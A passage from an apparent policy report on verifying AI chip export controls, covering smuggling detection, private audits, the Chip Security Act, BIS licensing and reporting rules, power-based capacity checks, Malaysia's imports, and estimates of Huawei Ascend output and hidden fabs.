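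Finding smuggled chips doesn't always lead to their recovery. In July, members of the House committee pressed Kessler about BIS guidance from 31 May that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained by smuggling or through loopholes. If companies can keep smuggled chips, a verifier has to detect a diversion before the chips reach their final user, and a check six months later is much less useful.

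### Accredited private auditors

Grunewald and a co-author, Onni Aarne, propose that private firms do most of the checking. BIS would accredit the firms and approve their inspection plans. Importers of certain goods, such as AI chips, would have to hire an accredited firm, either as a condition of a licence or in exchange for not needing one. The firm would visit the data centre at random times, count the servers, examine a few more closely and report suspected violations to BIS. Accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and manufacturers could apply for accreditation.

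Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. For two million chips, auditors would make 1,680 visits a year, more than BIS makes worldwide for all products.

Both numbers are uncertain. The budget works out at about $3,000 a visit, which seems low for sending a trained inspector to a data centre to test hardware. But even at ten times the price, the audits would cost only 0.05% of what the chips did.

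The detection rate is more fragile, because it depends on how many sites hold the chips. In six months, auditors would make 420 visits per million chips. If they chose sites at random from 140 equal-sized data centres, each site would have a 95% chance of at least one visit. With 1,000 such sites, the chance would fall to 34%. Grunewald assumes that auditors visit larger sites more often, which helps when most chips are in a few large data centres, but smuggled chips may be more likely to come from small buyers.

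NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an earlier essay on compliance audits, similarly objects that a few bad actors probably account for much of the diversion, so easy, scripted audits of every distributor would accomplish little. Auditors could address this by making some visits at random, so that everyone risks inspection, and using the rest to check suspicious buyers.

Importers would also choose and pay their own inspectors. An auditor with a reputation for finding missing chips might struggle to win customers, particularly among the importers that most need checking. Under Grunewald's safeguard, BIS could penalise a firm that failed to carry out its plan. BIS could go further by assigning auditors itself, or repeating some of their inspections and comparing the results.

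Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three government staff could set up the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. According to Avellar, no accreditation system existed as of July 2026.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make some form of tracking compulsory by requiring exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026.

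The committee's text of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the approved destination and signals that reveal the chip's location. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" doesn't mean random or short-notice, so an operator could have time to prepare. The criticism is sound, though Rehman is a blogger with no legal background. The department could fix this in its regulations. It would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a mechanism.

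The chip industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether location signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips and co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100 chips. A prototype shows that the method can work on a chip, but it is weaker evidence that millions of chips would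 respond reliably from behind the firewalls of data centres whose operators may not want them to.

By mid-November 2026, the Act was still not law. Lawmakers were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House had passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. Rehman expected the final text in December.

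### New licences, monthly reports and remote users

Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued a rule in November 2026 that tightens the conditions for foundries and packaging firms and requires a licence to send advanced AI chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The US government considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries. BIS will judge each application separately, taking into account how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with US officials. Four of the five countries are in Southeast Asia, a region that Grunewald says BIS covers with a single officer.

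An exporter doesn't need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but must then report to BIS every month. Suppose an exporter sends 8,000 chips in March 2027 to a Malaysian data centre owned by an American cloud company. By the first business day of April, the exporter must report the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its performance, the quantity and the date.

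National Law Review's list of what the reports must contain does not include serial numbers. BIS could use the reports to add up the shipments to Malaysia and ask a data centre to account for 8,000 chips. But if investigators later found one of those chips in China, the reports alone would not link it to that shipment. The investigators would need the exporter's or manufacturer's records, which a register would already have collected.

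The rule also covers chips that stay where the exporter sent them. A Chinese company can rent computing capacity in a foreign data centre and use it over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called this a path of least resistance around controls on physical shipments. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS calculates total processing performance by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The limit equals roughly 760 H100 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers.

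Data centres that share computing work count as one site for this purpose, but a customer that rented smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres might stay below the limit at each. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also applies to a company outside China that trains or provides models for a Chinese one, so putting another firm's name on the contract isn't enough to avoid it. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt, though Katten points out that BIS's introduction to the rule appears to contradict this exception.

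The obligation continues after delivery. If the Malaysian data centre began renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company in 2028, its operator would need a licence from BIS, even though the chips had not moved and the original sale was legal. Data centres that already had such customers had 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the operator refuses to provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

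Location checks don't help enforce this part of the rule. Avellar recommends screening buyers' ownership before the sale and comparing a customer's stated purpose with company records and its known line of business. The ownership check can catch a hidden Chinese parent company, but it can't reveal a customer the buyer takes on a year later. To find such a customer, an inspector would have to see the data centre's contracts, billing records and logs of computing use, which its other customers may want to keep private.

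## Comparing chip shipments with demand and installed capacity

A verifier who can't follow every chip can still compare totals. A country or company that has received 100,000 AI chips should have data centres to hold them, enough electricity to run them and customers for the computing. The number it has to explain is:

chips to explain = chips received − chips re-exported − chips retired − chips in storage or awaiting installation

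If the known data centres could run only 60,000 of these chips, the verifier would have reason to ask about the other 40,000. Export controllers could ask an importer before granting its next licence, and inspectors under an international agreement could ask a member state.

### Limits on tobacco and narcotics

Tobacco smugglers buy cigarettes in a low-tax country and sell them in a high-tax one. A manufacturer can supply this trade, knowingly or not, by shipping more to the low-tax country than its smokers use. The *Protocol To Eliminate Illicit Trade In Tobacco Products* (2012), a World Health Organization treaty, therefore requires governments to make companies supply tobacco "only in amounts commensurate with the demand" in the intended market. A country with a million smokers who average 15 cigarettes a day uses about 5.5 billion a year. If manufacturers shipped it 12 billion, they would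 be supplying about 6.5 billion more than its smokers use.

Governments apply this test when they license a manufacturer and again when it sells. The applicant states its production capacity, the serial numbers of its machines and the market it intends to supply. Once licensed, the manufacturer must monitor whether each customer's purchases fit demand in that market. It must also account for the materials it uses and give the authorities its stock levels and market forecasts if they ask.

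In 2013, before the protocol took effect, a British parliamentary committee reported that the supply of some brands of hand-rolling tobacco to some countries in 2011 had exceeded legitimate demand there by 240%. Smugglers could bring the excess back to Britain untaxed. Re-export makes such a surplus harder to interpret. In South East Asia, traders have imported so many finished cigarettes for repacking and resale abroad that officials lost control of where they went.

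The protocol doesn't explain how to calculate demand, so companies and governments can disagree about whether a shipment is too large. Reporting is also incomplete. According to the WHO FCTC Secretariat, which administers the protocol, 46 of the 69 parties due to report in 2025 did so.

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty, sets a firmer limit. Each government estimates how much of each controlled drug, such as morphine, it will need in the coming year for patients, research, manufacturing and stocks. The International Narcotics Control Board, a panel of independent experts, examines the estimates and makes one for any country that doesn't submit its own. If a country estimates that it needs 100 kg of morphine but trade reports show that it has received 110 kg, the Board can notify the exporting countries. They must then refuse further shipments that year unless the importer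 files a higher estimate and explains it, or patients urgently need the drug.

A government can overstate its needs under this system, but it has to declare a figure first. Officials can then compare imports with that figure instead of arguing about market demand.

### Chips sold, owned and located

No government or company has to file such an estimate for AI chips. The nearest public substitute is the work of Epoch AI, which estimates world sales, divides them among owners and searches for the data centres that hold the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten used this work in July 2026 to ask how much computing capacity could be hidden from an international agreement. The first three rows below show how they break down the world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and the last shows a newer estimate from Epoch AI.

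| Category | Share of world AI computing capacity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners | 78% (15.7 million H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 6% (1.12 million) | End of 2025 |
| Other owners | 17% (3.36 million) | End of 2025 |
| Capacity in located data centres | 45% (90% interval of 30–78%) | 6 November 2026 |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that only 15% of the world's AI computing capacity has been located. That figure seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which counted about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and 44% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The database has since grown to 99 sites. The share rises slowly because the world total is also growing.

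Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides estimated sales among companies using financial disclosures, analysts' reports and news of large purchases. It doesn't trace individual chips from factory to buyer, so a chip that Microsoft bought and later lost would still count as Microsoft's.

The "other owners" category mostly covers customers outside the groups that Epoch AI estimates separately, so it would be wrong to treat these untraced chips as hidden. Many of the owners are smaller companies that a government could identify from sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this group too.

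A chip's location can also be unknown even when its owner is well known. Five American technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If their share is still about the same, more than a third of their capacity must be in buildings that Epoch AI hasn't located, even if they own all the capacity it has located. Epoch AI prioritises large sites, covers mostly the United States and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It also has trouble with Amazon's standard buildings, which can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside.

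Some of the missing capacity has been sold but not yet switched on. Nvidia, for example, books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Even if no one were hiding chips, the one-quarter lag described earlier would leave about a fifth of the capacity sold by the end of 2025 outside any working data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that about a million chips may be unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is uncertain because it depends on estimates of chip sales, and most of Epoch AI's intervals for those sales span roughly a factor of two. Errors in the individual estimates partly cancel in the world total, but a million H100-equivalents is only 5% of that total, so an error of that size could double the number unaccounted for or eliminate it.

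Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty because Epoch AI leaves them out of its Chinese total and may count some of them as belonging to the foreign company that first bought them. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI judges that smuggling could involve significant numbers of chips, but probably not the millions that China would need to come much closer to the large American companies.

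### A power check on one data centre

A verifier can use electricity to test a claim about a particular site. A running chip turns almost all the power it uses into heat, which the data centre has to remove. Large sites put much of their cooling equipment outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and fans, and estimates how much heat they can remove. It then allows for heat from lighting and power supplies to estimate the site's IT power, the power available to computers.

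At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and from this estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document implied almost exactly the same figure. Misidentifying equipment can cause large errors, however. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

To convert power into chips, the verifier divides:

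number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead covers the rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 for Nvidia's densest Blackwell servers. Each B200 chip in these servers can draw about 1.2 kW, so it needs about 2.1 kW of IT power with overhead included.

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, is the largest in Epoch AI's database, with 1,246 MW of IT power. If it held only B200s, it could run about 597,000 of them. Suppose, hypothetically, that shipping records listed 600,000 B200s for the site. Those chips would need 1,253 MW, which is close to the estimate. If the records listed 900,000, the chips would need about 1,880 MW, and the verifier would have to ask where some 300,000 of them were.

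Smaller gaps would be inconclusive. Epoch AI finds that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the same margin applied to Colossus 2, the site could have room for between 426,000 and 835,000 B200s. A list of 700,000 B200s would then not look excessive, though a list of 900,000 still would.

The estimate also has to be current. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 rose within days from 946 MW to 1,246 MW, an increase large enough to power about 144,000 B200s. A verifier using the older figure could have mistaken a recent expansion for a large diversion.

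Even an exact figure for power capacity would show only how many chips a site could run. If the owner of 600,000 chips secretly sold 100,000, the cooling towers would look the same. Metered power use is better evidence, but data centres typically use only 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. That variation could hide the sale of a sixth of the chips.

Inspectors under an international agreement could ask the operator to run every chip at full load for an hour while they watched the meter. Removing 100,000 B200s would lower the reading by about 209 MW. But a dishonest operator could make up the difference with electric heaters, so inspectors would still need to check a random sample of chips.

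The first difficulty with small sites is finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four below that size. They estimate that 10 MW can power about 10,000 H100s. A smuggler could keep every site below 10 MW by dividing 100,000 chips among 20 ordinary-looking buildings. Electricity records might help, though many factories and hospitals use as much power as these sites would.

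### Malaysia's imports

Malaysia's imports of AI hardware have surged, and there are at least four plausible explanations. New data centres need the chips, traders may re-export them, smugglers may send them to China, and foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may buy them. More than one of these is probably true.

There is a strong case that new data centres could explain a rise in Malaysia's imports. Epoch AI puts the IT power of DayOne Nusajaya, in the southern state of Johor, at 473 MW, and lists a second large site nearby at Kempas. It estimates that servers and networking equipment cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, Nusajaya alone could take about $12.3 billion of hardware. An increase of several billion dollars would therefore not be suspicious in itself if it came at about the time the site was being fitted out.

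Power capacity estimates are too imprecise to rule out smuggling, however. Applying Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 to Nusajaya gives a range of $8.8 billion to $17.2 billion. According to an estimate mentioned earlier, smugglers brought more than 100,000 chips into China in 2024 across all routes. At $50,000 each, those chips would be worth about $5 billion, which is about as much as the possible error at this one site.

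Customs records usually give only a value and a broad product category, which may combine AI servers with ordinary computers. They can also count the same hardware twice if a company imports parts, builds servers and exports them. Epoch AI launched an explorer in October 2026 that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI chip imports. A verifier could start with these estimates but would have to subtract re-exports before comparing them with data centre capacity.

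| Explanation | What a verifier would expect to find | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| New data centres | Enough power and cooling, with the chips in place | Random sample of serial numbers on site |
| Re-export | Matching import records in another country | Comparison of both countries' records |
| Smuggling | Chips missing from the declared site, or a site too small to hold them | Site visit, then shipping and payment records |
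| Purchases by Chinese-owned subsidiaries | Chips in place, but a buyer with a Chinese parent | Ownership records |

Under the last explanation, the chips would pass every test of installed capacity. They could be in Malaysia, powered and used as the buyer said they would be. US export controllers would be concerned with who owns the buyer. The rule on H200 exports that BIS issued in January 2026 kept a presumption of denial for companies outside China with Chinese headquarters or parents, so BIS will normally refuse them a licence. BIS addressed purchases by such subsidiaries in the 31 May guidance that members of Congress later questioned.

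Prosecutors in the cases described earlier allege that smugglers routed chips through Malaysia, so some diversion is likely, but the cases don't show how much of the surge was due to diversion. The monthly reports and licences that BIS introduced in November 2026 should give a better count of chips entering the country, though their value will depend on whether anyone compares that count with the chips inside the data centres.

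### The limit on H200 exports to China

American officials now use a fixed ratio for the H200 instead of asking how many chips China needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for exports of the H200, and other chips below certain performance limits, from the United States to China and Macau. BIS now considers each application individually if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

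One condition caps total shipments to China and Macau at half of shipments to US customers. The US total is counted from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. If US customers had received a million H200s, customers in China and Macau could receive up to 500,000 between them. The limit would rise as US customers bought more H200s, but not if they switched to newer chips.

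The rule's introduction describes the limit in terms of products shipped, but the binding text uses total processing performance, the measure of speed that BIS also applies to remote computing. Both versions allow the same number of chips if every chip has the same specification. If the manufacturer sold China a version with 80% of the American chip's performance, and BIS treated both as the same product, the performance limit would allow 625,000 chips instead of 500,000. The exporter must report the specifications and explain any changes to them.

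Exports to China are probably the easier side of the ratio to count. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for shipments from other countries, and an American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment in the United States before it is exported. All H200s that reach China lawfully under this policy should therefore pass through American customs. The laboratory, which can't have a financial stake in the buyer or seller, confirms the chips' performance, but its tests can't show how many chips Americans have bought.

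Checking the American total requires sales records for each product and evidence of where customers installed it. Suppose an exporter reports a million H200s sold for use in the United States, but 200,000 of them went to American companies' data centres abroad. The correct export limit is 400,000, half of the remaining 800,000, so an exporter using the false total could send 100,000 too many. BIS would have to check data centres in the United States, but its end-use officers work abroad.

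An exporter also needs to know what its competitors have sold. Nvidia might know how many H200s it made, but a company that builds H200s into servers may know only its own sales. If several companies each calculated the limit without counting the others' exports, they could exceed it together. BIS receives all the applications, so it can more easily keep a running total.

The condition on foundry capacity for American customers is harder to check because it depends on what the foundry would otherwise have made. In an illustrative calculation using the 2025 supply figures given earlier, making 500,000 H200s would take about 0.5% of the year's advanced logic wafers, but nearly 3% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 3% of the world's HBM. Logic wafers are therefore the least sensitive measure of whether these exports would reduce supply to American customers.

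The foundry condition doesn't mention memory, but another condition would cover a memory shortage. The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay any of its American customers' orders for advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. BIS could compare promised delivery dates before and after the exports began, but it would still have to decide whether the exports or growth in American demand had caused any delay.

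### When demand has no ceiling

The main objection to comparing AI chip shipments with demand is that nobody knows how much computing the world will want. A smoker can use only so many cigarettes, and a hospital's need for morphine depends on its patients, but an AI company can always train a larger model or serve more users. With the market also growing about 2.5-fold a year, almost any order can look reasonable.

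Demand forecasts differ too much to settle whether chips have been diverted. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips. An analyst who expects its needs to double each year would forecast 40,000 in two years, while one who expects them to triple would forecast 90,000. Neither assumption is unreasonable in this market, but if the lower forecast were correct, a verifier who accepted the higher one could overlook 50,000 diverted chips.

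High demand can also cause diversion. Chinese companies want more advanced chips than US rules let them buy, so if a verifier compared shipments with a forecast of what those companies want, smuggled chips would look like part of a normal market. Capacity accounting therefore counts only legitimate demand. For AI chips, a verifier can establish this from orders, installations and permitted quotas, without a forecast.

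An order specifies a customer, a quantity and a delivery date. A signed contract with a deposit is stronger evidence than a sales projection, particularly if the verifier can confirm it with the customer. Orders can still exceed real demand. During a shortage, an honest company may order the same capacity from two suppliers and plan to cancel one order. A shell company can also invent customers, as the concerns about Sophgo's orders illustrate.

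Installations are harder to fake. A smuggler who built a data centre to justify an order for 50,000 B200s would need about 104 MW of IT power. At Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and utilities, the data centre would cost about $1.25 billion, half the price of the chips at $50,000 each. A shell with dummy cooling units would cost far less, so an inspector would need to confirm that the power supply worked.

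Governments can set a quota without estimating the buyer's needs or agreeing on how much computing is useful, as long as they can count the chips. The H200 ratio is one such quota, and the annual cap on chip production in the draft AI agreement would be another. Governments still have to choose a number low enough to limit diversion but high enough not to hold back lawful users.

The three measures work better together. Suppose a company has firm customer orders that require 50,000 chips, a quota of 40,000 and enough power for 30,000 on the delivery date. An export controller could license 30,000 chips now and another 10,000 once the company had connected more power. The company could apply for a larger quota as it grew, much as governments file higher estimates of their narcotics needs during the year.

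The verifier would also have to subtract chips already delivered to the same site. Otherwise a company with one half-empty data centre could use the same spare power to justify several orders, then sell all but the first shipment.

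## Production outside the monitored supply chain

Verifiers can compare shipments with installed capacity only for chips that appear in somebody's shipping records. A country that makes its own chips can withhold those records. Its plants may be well known but closed to verifiers, or they may be secret, in which case verifiers have to find them before they can ask for access.

China's fabs are the main example of known plants that inspectors cannot enter. Export control officials still need an estimate of what these fabs make to judge whether their restrictions are working, and negotiators would need one to judge whether a Chinese declaration was believable.

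### The parts of a Chinese AI chip

Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's best-known AI chips. Its main model in 2025, the 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each and 128 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei gets logic dies from SMIC, China's leading foundry, but it also had a large stock that TSMC had made for Sophgo. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts that stock at more than 2.9 million dies, close to the higher of the two estimates given earlier. That would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs if none failed in packaging.

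SMIC has no EUV machines, so it relies on repeated exposures with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, reports that this probably lowers yield. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, which implies about 0.26 defects per cm². At that density, a wafer would yield about 14 good dies of the 910C's size, enough for seven chips. The Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 design, uses two dies of about 400 mm², and the same wafer would yield about 50 of them, enough for 25 chips. An analyst who counted SMIC's wafers correctly but assumed the wrong design could therefore misestimate the number of chips by more than a factor of three.

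Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that SMIC could start 45,000 wafers a month on 7-nanometre and finer processes at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. They add that 20,000 or fewer of these wafers would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. They presumably mean millions a year, because 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even if none are defective.

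SMIC's published capacity doesn't resolve this because it covers the whole company. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, puts the total at about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month in September 2026. That equals about 500,000 300 mm wafers, so the advanced lines would be only about an eighth of the total.

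SMIC also makes chips more slowly than TSMC. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. An analyst who applied TSMC's timing to Ascends finished in December would start looking for their wafers in September's records, but SMIC would have started them around April.

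Memory is harder for China to replace than logic dies. Patel and colleagues count about 13 million foreign HBM stacks that China obtained, mostly from Samsung before US controls took effect. These would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, which use eight stacks each. CXMT (China's largest memory manufacturer) and the smaller XMC are only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

Huawei has partly designed around the shortage. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* reports the company's announcement that one version of the new chip, the 950PR, would use HBM developed in-house. Epoch AI doubts this because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. It thinks the 950PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower. If so, a verifier who tracked only HBM would miss the most common Ascend chip of 2026.

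### Why the estimates disagree

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to 聯合新聞網's *美商務部談出口管制 限縮華為AI晶片產量*. Three months later, Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 and called Kessler's figure significantly inaccurate.

People familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg they expected the company to produce about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* adds that the whole Ascend line could reach 1.6 million dies.

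| Source | Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Ascend chips |
| IEEE ComSoc | 2025 | About 300,000 | 910C chips only |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | All Ascend chips |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | All Ascend chips, including those with TSMC dies |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that CXMT's HBM could support |
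| IEEE ComSoc | 2026 | About 600,000 | 910C chips only |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | All Ascend chips |
| Gulf News | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies, including stock |

The two largest figures for 2026 differ by about a factor of two when both are counted in chips. Each chip has two dies, so the 1.6 million dies reported by Bloomberg's sources would make at most 800,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's 1.5 million. The Bloomberg figure also includes dies that Huawei already had in stock, not just new production.

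It is unclear whether Kessler counted chips built from TSMC's dies. Leaving them out would lower his figure, but it wouldn't reconcile it with the forecast from Patel and colleagues, who expected SMIC alone to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. The remaining disagreement must come from SMIC's yield or the share of its wafers used for Huawei's AI chips. At 14 good dies a wafer, 200,000 910Cs would take about 5% of the 45,000-wafer capacity, and a million would take about 26%. Nobody outside SMIC and Huawei knows which share is more accurate.

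Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is almost the same as Patel and colleagues', but the two estimates aren't independent. Both start from about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, and Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis, which published Patel and colleagues' work.

For 2026, the disagreement is mainly about memory. Patel and colleagues expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, leaving Huawei unable to make even a million chips. Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million consists of 750,000 950PRs without HBM, 430,000 910Cs with HBM from the old stock, and 320,000 950DTs, a version of the new chip that does need HBM. Domestic HBM supports 240,000 of the 950DTs, close to Patel and colleagues' forecast, and smuggled HBM supports the other 80,000. The 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's total, uses the kind of memory that Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable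 for leading language models. A verifier still has to count the 950PR, even if they are right about its usefulness.

The estimate of the old stock depends on how many stacks Huawei received and how many it has used. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. If Huawei then made 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, and lost a fifth of its packages, it used about 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same loss rate. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000 chips, and at 90% it would be enough for 410,000.

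The evidence for the other 150,000 of the 430,000 910Cs is weaker. Epoch AI assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save some of its old stock for 2026. It infers the amount from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

Timing matters even more for domestic HBM. Epoch AI treats the forecasts of CXMT's HBM capacity as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Together, these two choices cut its estimate of chips with domestic HBM from nearly a million to 240,000.

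These figures cover only Huawei. Cambricon, a rival designer that also needs SMIC's wafers, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's, and the share would reach only 6% even at the extremes of its ranges. That is precise enough for an export controller who wants to know whether China is catching up, but an agreement that limits the absolute amount of computing would need a much more accurate count. The gap between Kessler's estimate for 2025 and Patel and colleagues' amounts to about 350,000 H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's 2026 average of about 0.6 H100-equivalents a chip.

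### What a hidden fab would need

Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret fabs for frontier AI chips to remain infeasible for the next few years, but they don't estimate how large such a fab would have to be.

An illustrative calculation suggests that an unmonitored fab could be small. Suppose a state wants 100,000 H100-equivalents a year and accepts chips like the Ascend 950DT, which Epoch AI rates at about half an H100. It would need 200,000 chips with two dies each. At 50 good dies a wafer, that takes 8,000 wafers a year, or about 670 a month. A year's blank wafers would weigh about a tonne. If a DUV machine made 150 exposures an hour for 600 hours a month and each wafer needed 60 exposures, one machine could handle 1,500 wafers a month. Packaging losses or worse yields would increase the number of wafers needed, but even three times as many would require only two machines.

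The hard part is supplying everything else the fab needs. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and a small fab needs nearly the same variety of machines as a large one, including those that deposit, etch, clean and inspect each layer. The table lists what a verifier might notice.

| Requirement | Possible sign | How a state might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Deliveries to an unknown or unlikely buyer | Shell companies, used machines, domestic copies |
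| Materials | Orders for blank wafers, special gases and light-sensitive coatings | Supplies bought through a legal fab |
| Power and cooling | A large, steady load and waste heat | A site inside an existing industrial complex |
| Specialists | Experienced engineers leaving known fabs | Staff on temporary assignment from a known fab |
| Maintenance | Repeated orders for spare parts, visits by service engineers | Stockpiled parts, or parts ordered for another plant |

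For a hypothetical agreement, Baker suggests using satellites to look for construction and checking suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases. Satellites can also reveal heat, with infrared sensors or by showing roofs where snow doesn't settle. But heat and electricity use would only narrow the search because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also use large amounts of power around the clock.

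Maintenance may be the most useful sign of undeclared production over time. A state can buy its machines before an agreement begins, but it has to maintain them for as long as it wants chips. If inspectors find in a manufacturer's records that it sent spare parts for twelve machines to a plant with only ten declared, they can ask where the other two are.

Yield would be another obstacle. Large fabs learn to reduce defects by processing many wafers, so a plant that starts 670 wafers a month would learn slowly. Its yield would be better if a known fab supplied recipes and engineers, but then more people would know about the secret plant.

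### Older machines, slow purchases and weaker chips

The claim that nobody could hide an advanced fab is most convincing for chips that require EUV lithography, because ASML makes every EUV machine and each one needs ASML's support.

Older machines weaken the claim. Patel and colleagues write that ASML's NXT:1980 DUV machines can make 7-nanometre-class chips, and that ASML may sell them to China, including to some SMIC sites. Because many fabs use such machines for ordinary chips, a delivery would look normal, and verifiers would have to learn what the buyer did with the machine.

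Gradual purchases of chipmaking machines can be harder to trace. SMIC stockpiles machines before new controls take effect, helped by Japanese and Dutch rules that often follow American ones months later or not at all. Huawei buys equipment for its own fabs and has set up a company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Copies made in China wouldn't appear in any foreign supplier's records.

Outsiders did notice Huawei's purchases, though. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's spending on chip-making equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest customer. SemiAnalysis also mapped Huawei's network of fabs. This is evidence that outsiders can find a programme costing billions of dollars a year, but much weaker evidence that they could find a plant with a few dozen machines. Finding Huawei's fabs also didn't show how many chips they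 would make.

Settling for less efficient chips lets a state use an older process in a fab that is easier to hide, but it makes the data centre harder to hide. With chips half as powerful as an H100, a secret data centre would need twice as many, along with the buildings and electricity to run them.

A country that already has advanced fabs would find it simpler to hide production in them than to build a secret fab. The 670 wafers a month in the example are about 1.5% of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity at the end of 2025. China could run them through a known fab, with trained staff and proven recipes, and leave them out of the records. Inspectors in China would therefore probably gain more from access to known fabs than from searching for hidden ones. A secret fab is more plausible in a state that has agreed to thorough inspections of every fab it declares.

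### Where tips about secret sites came from

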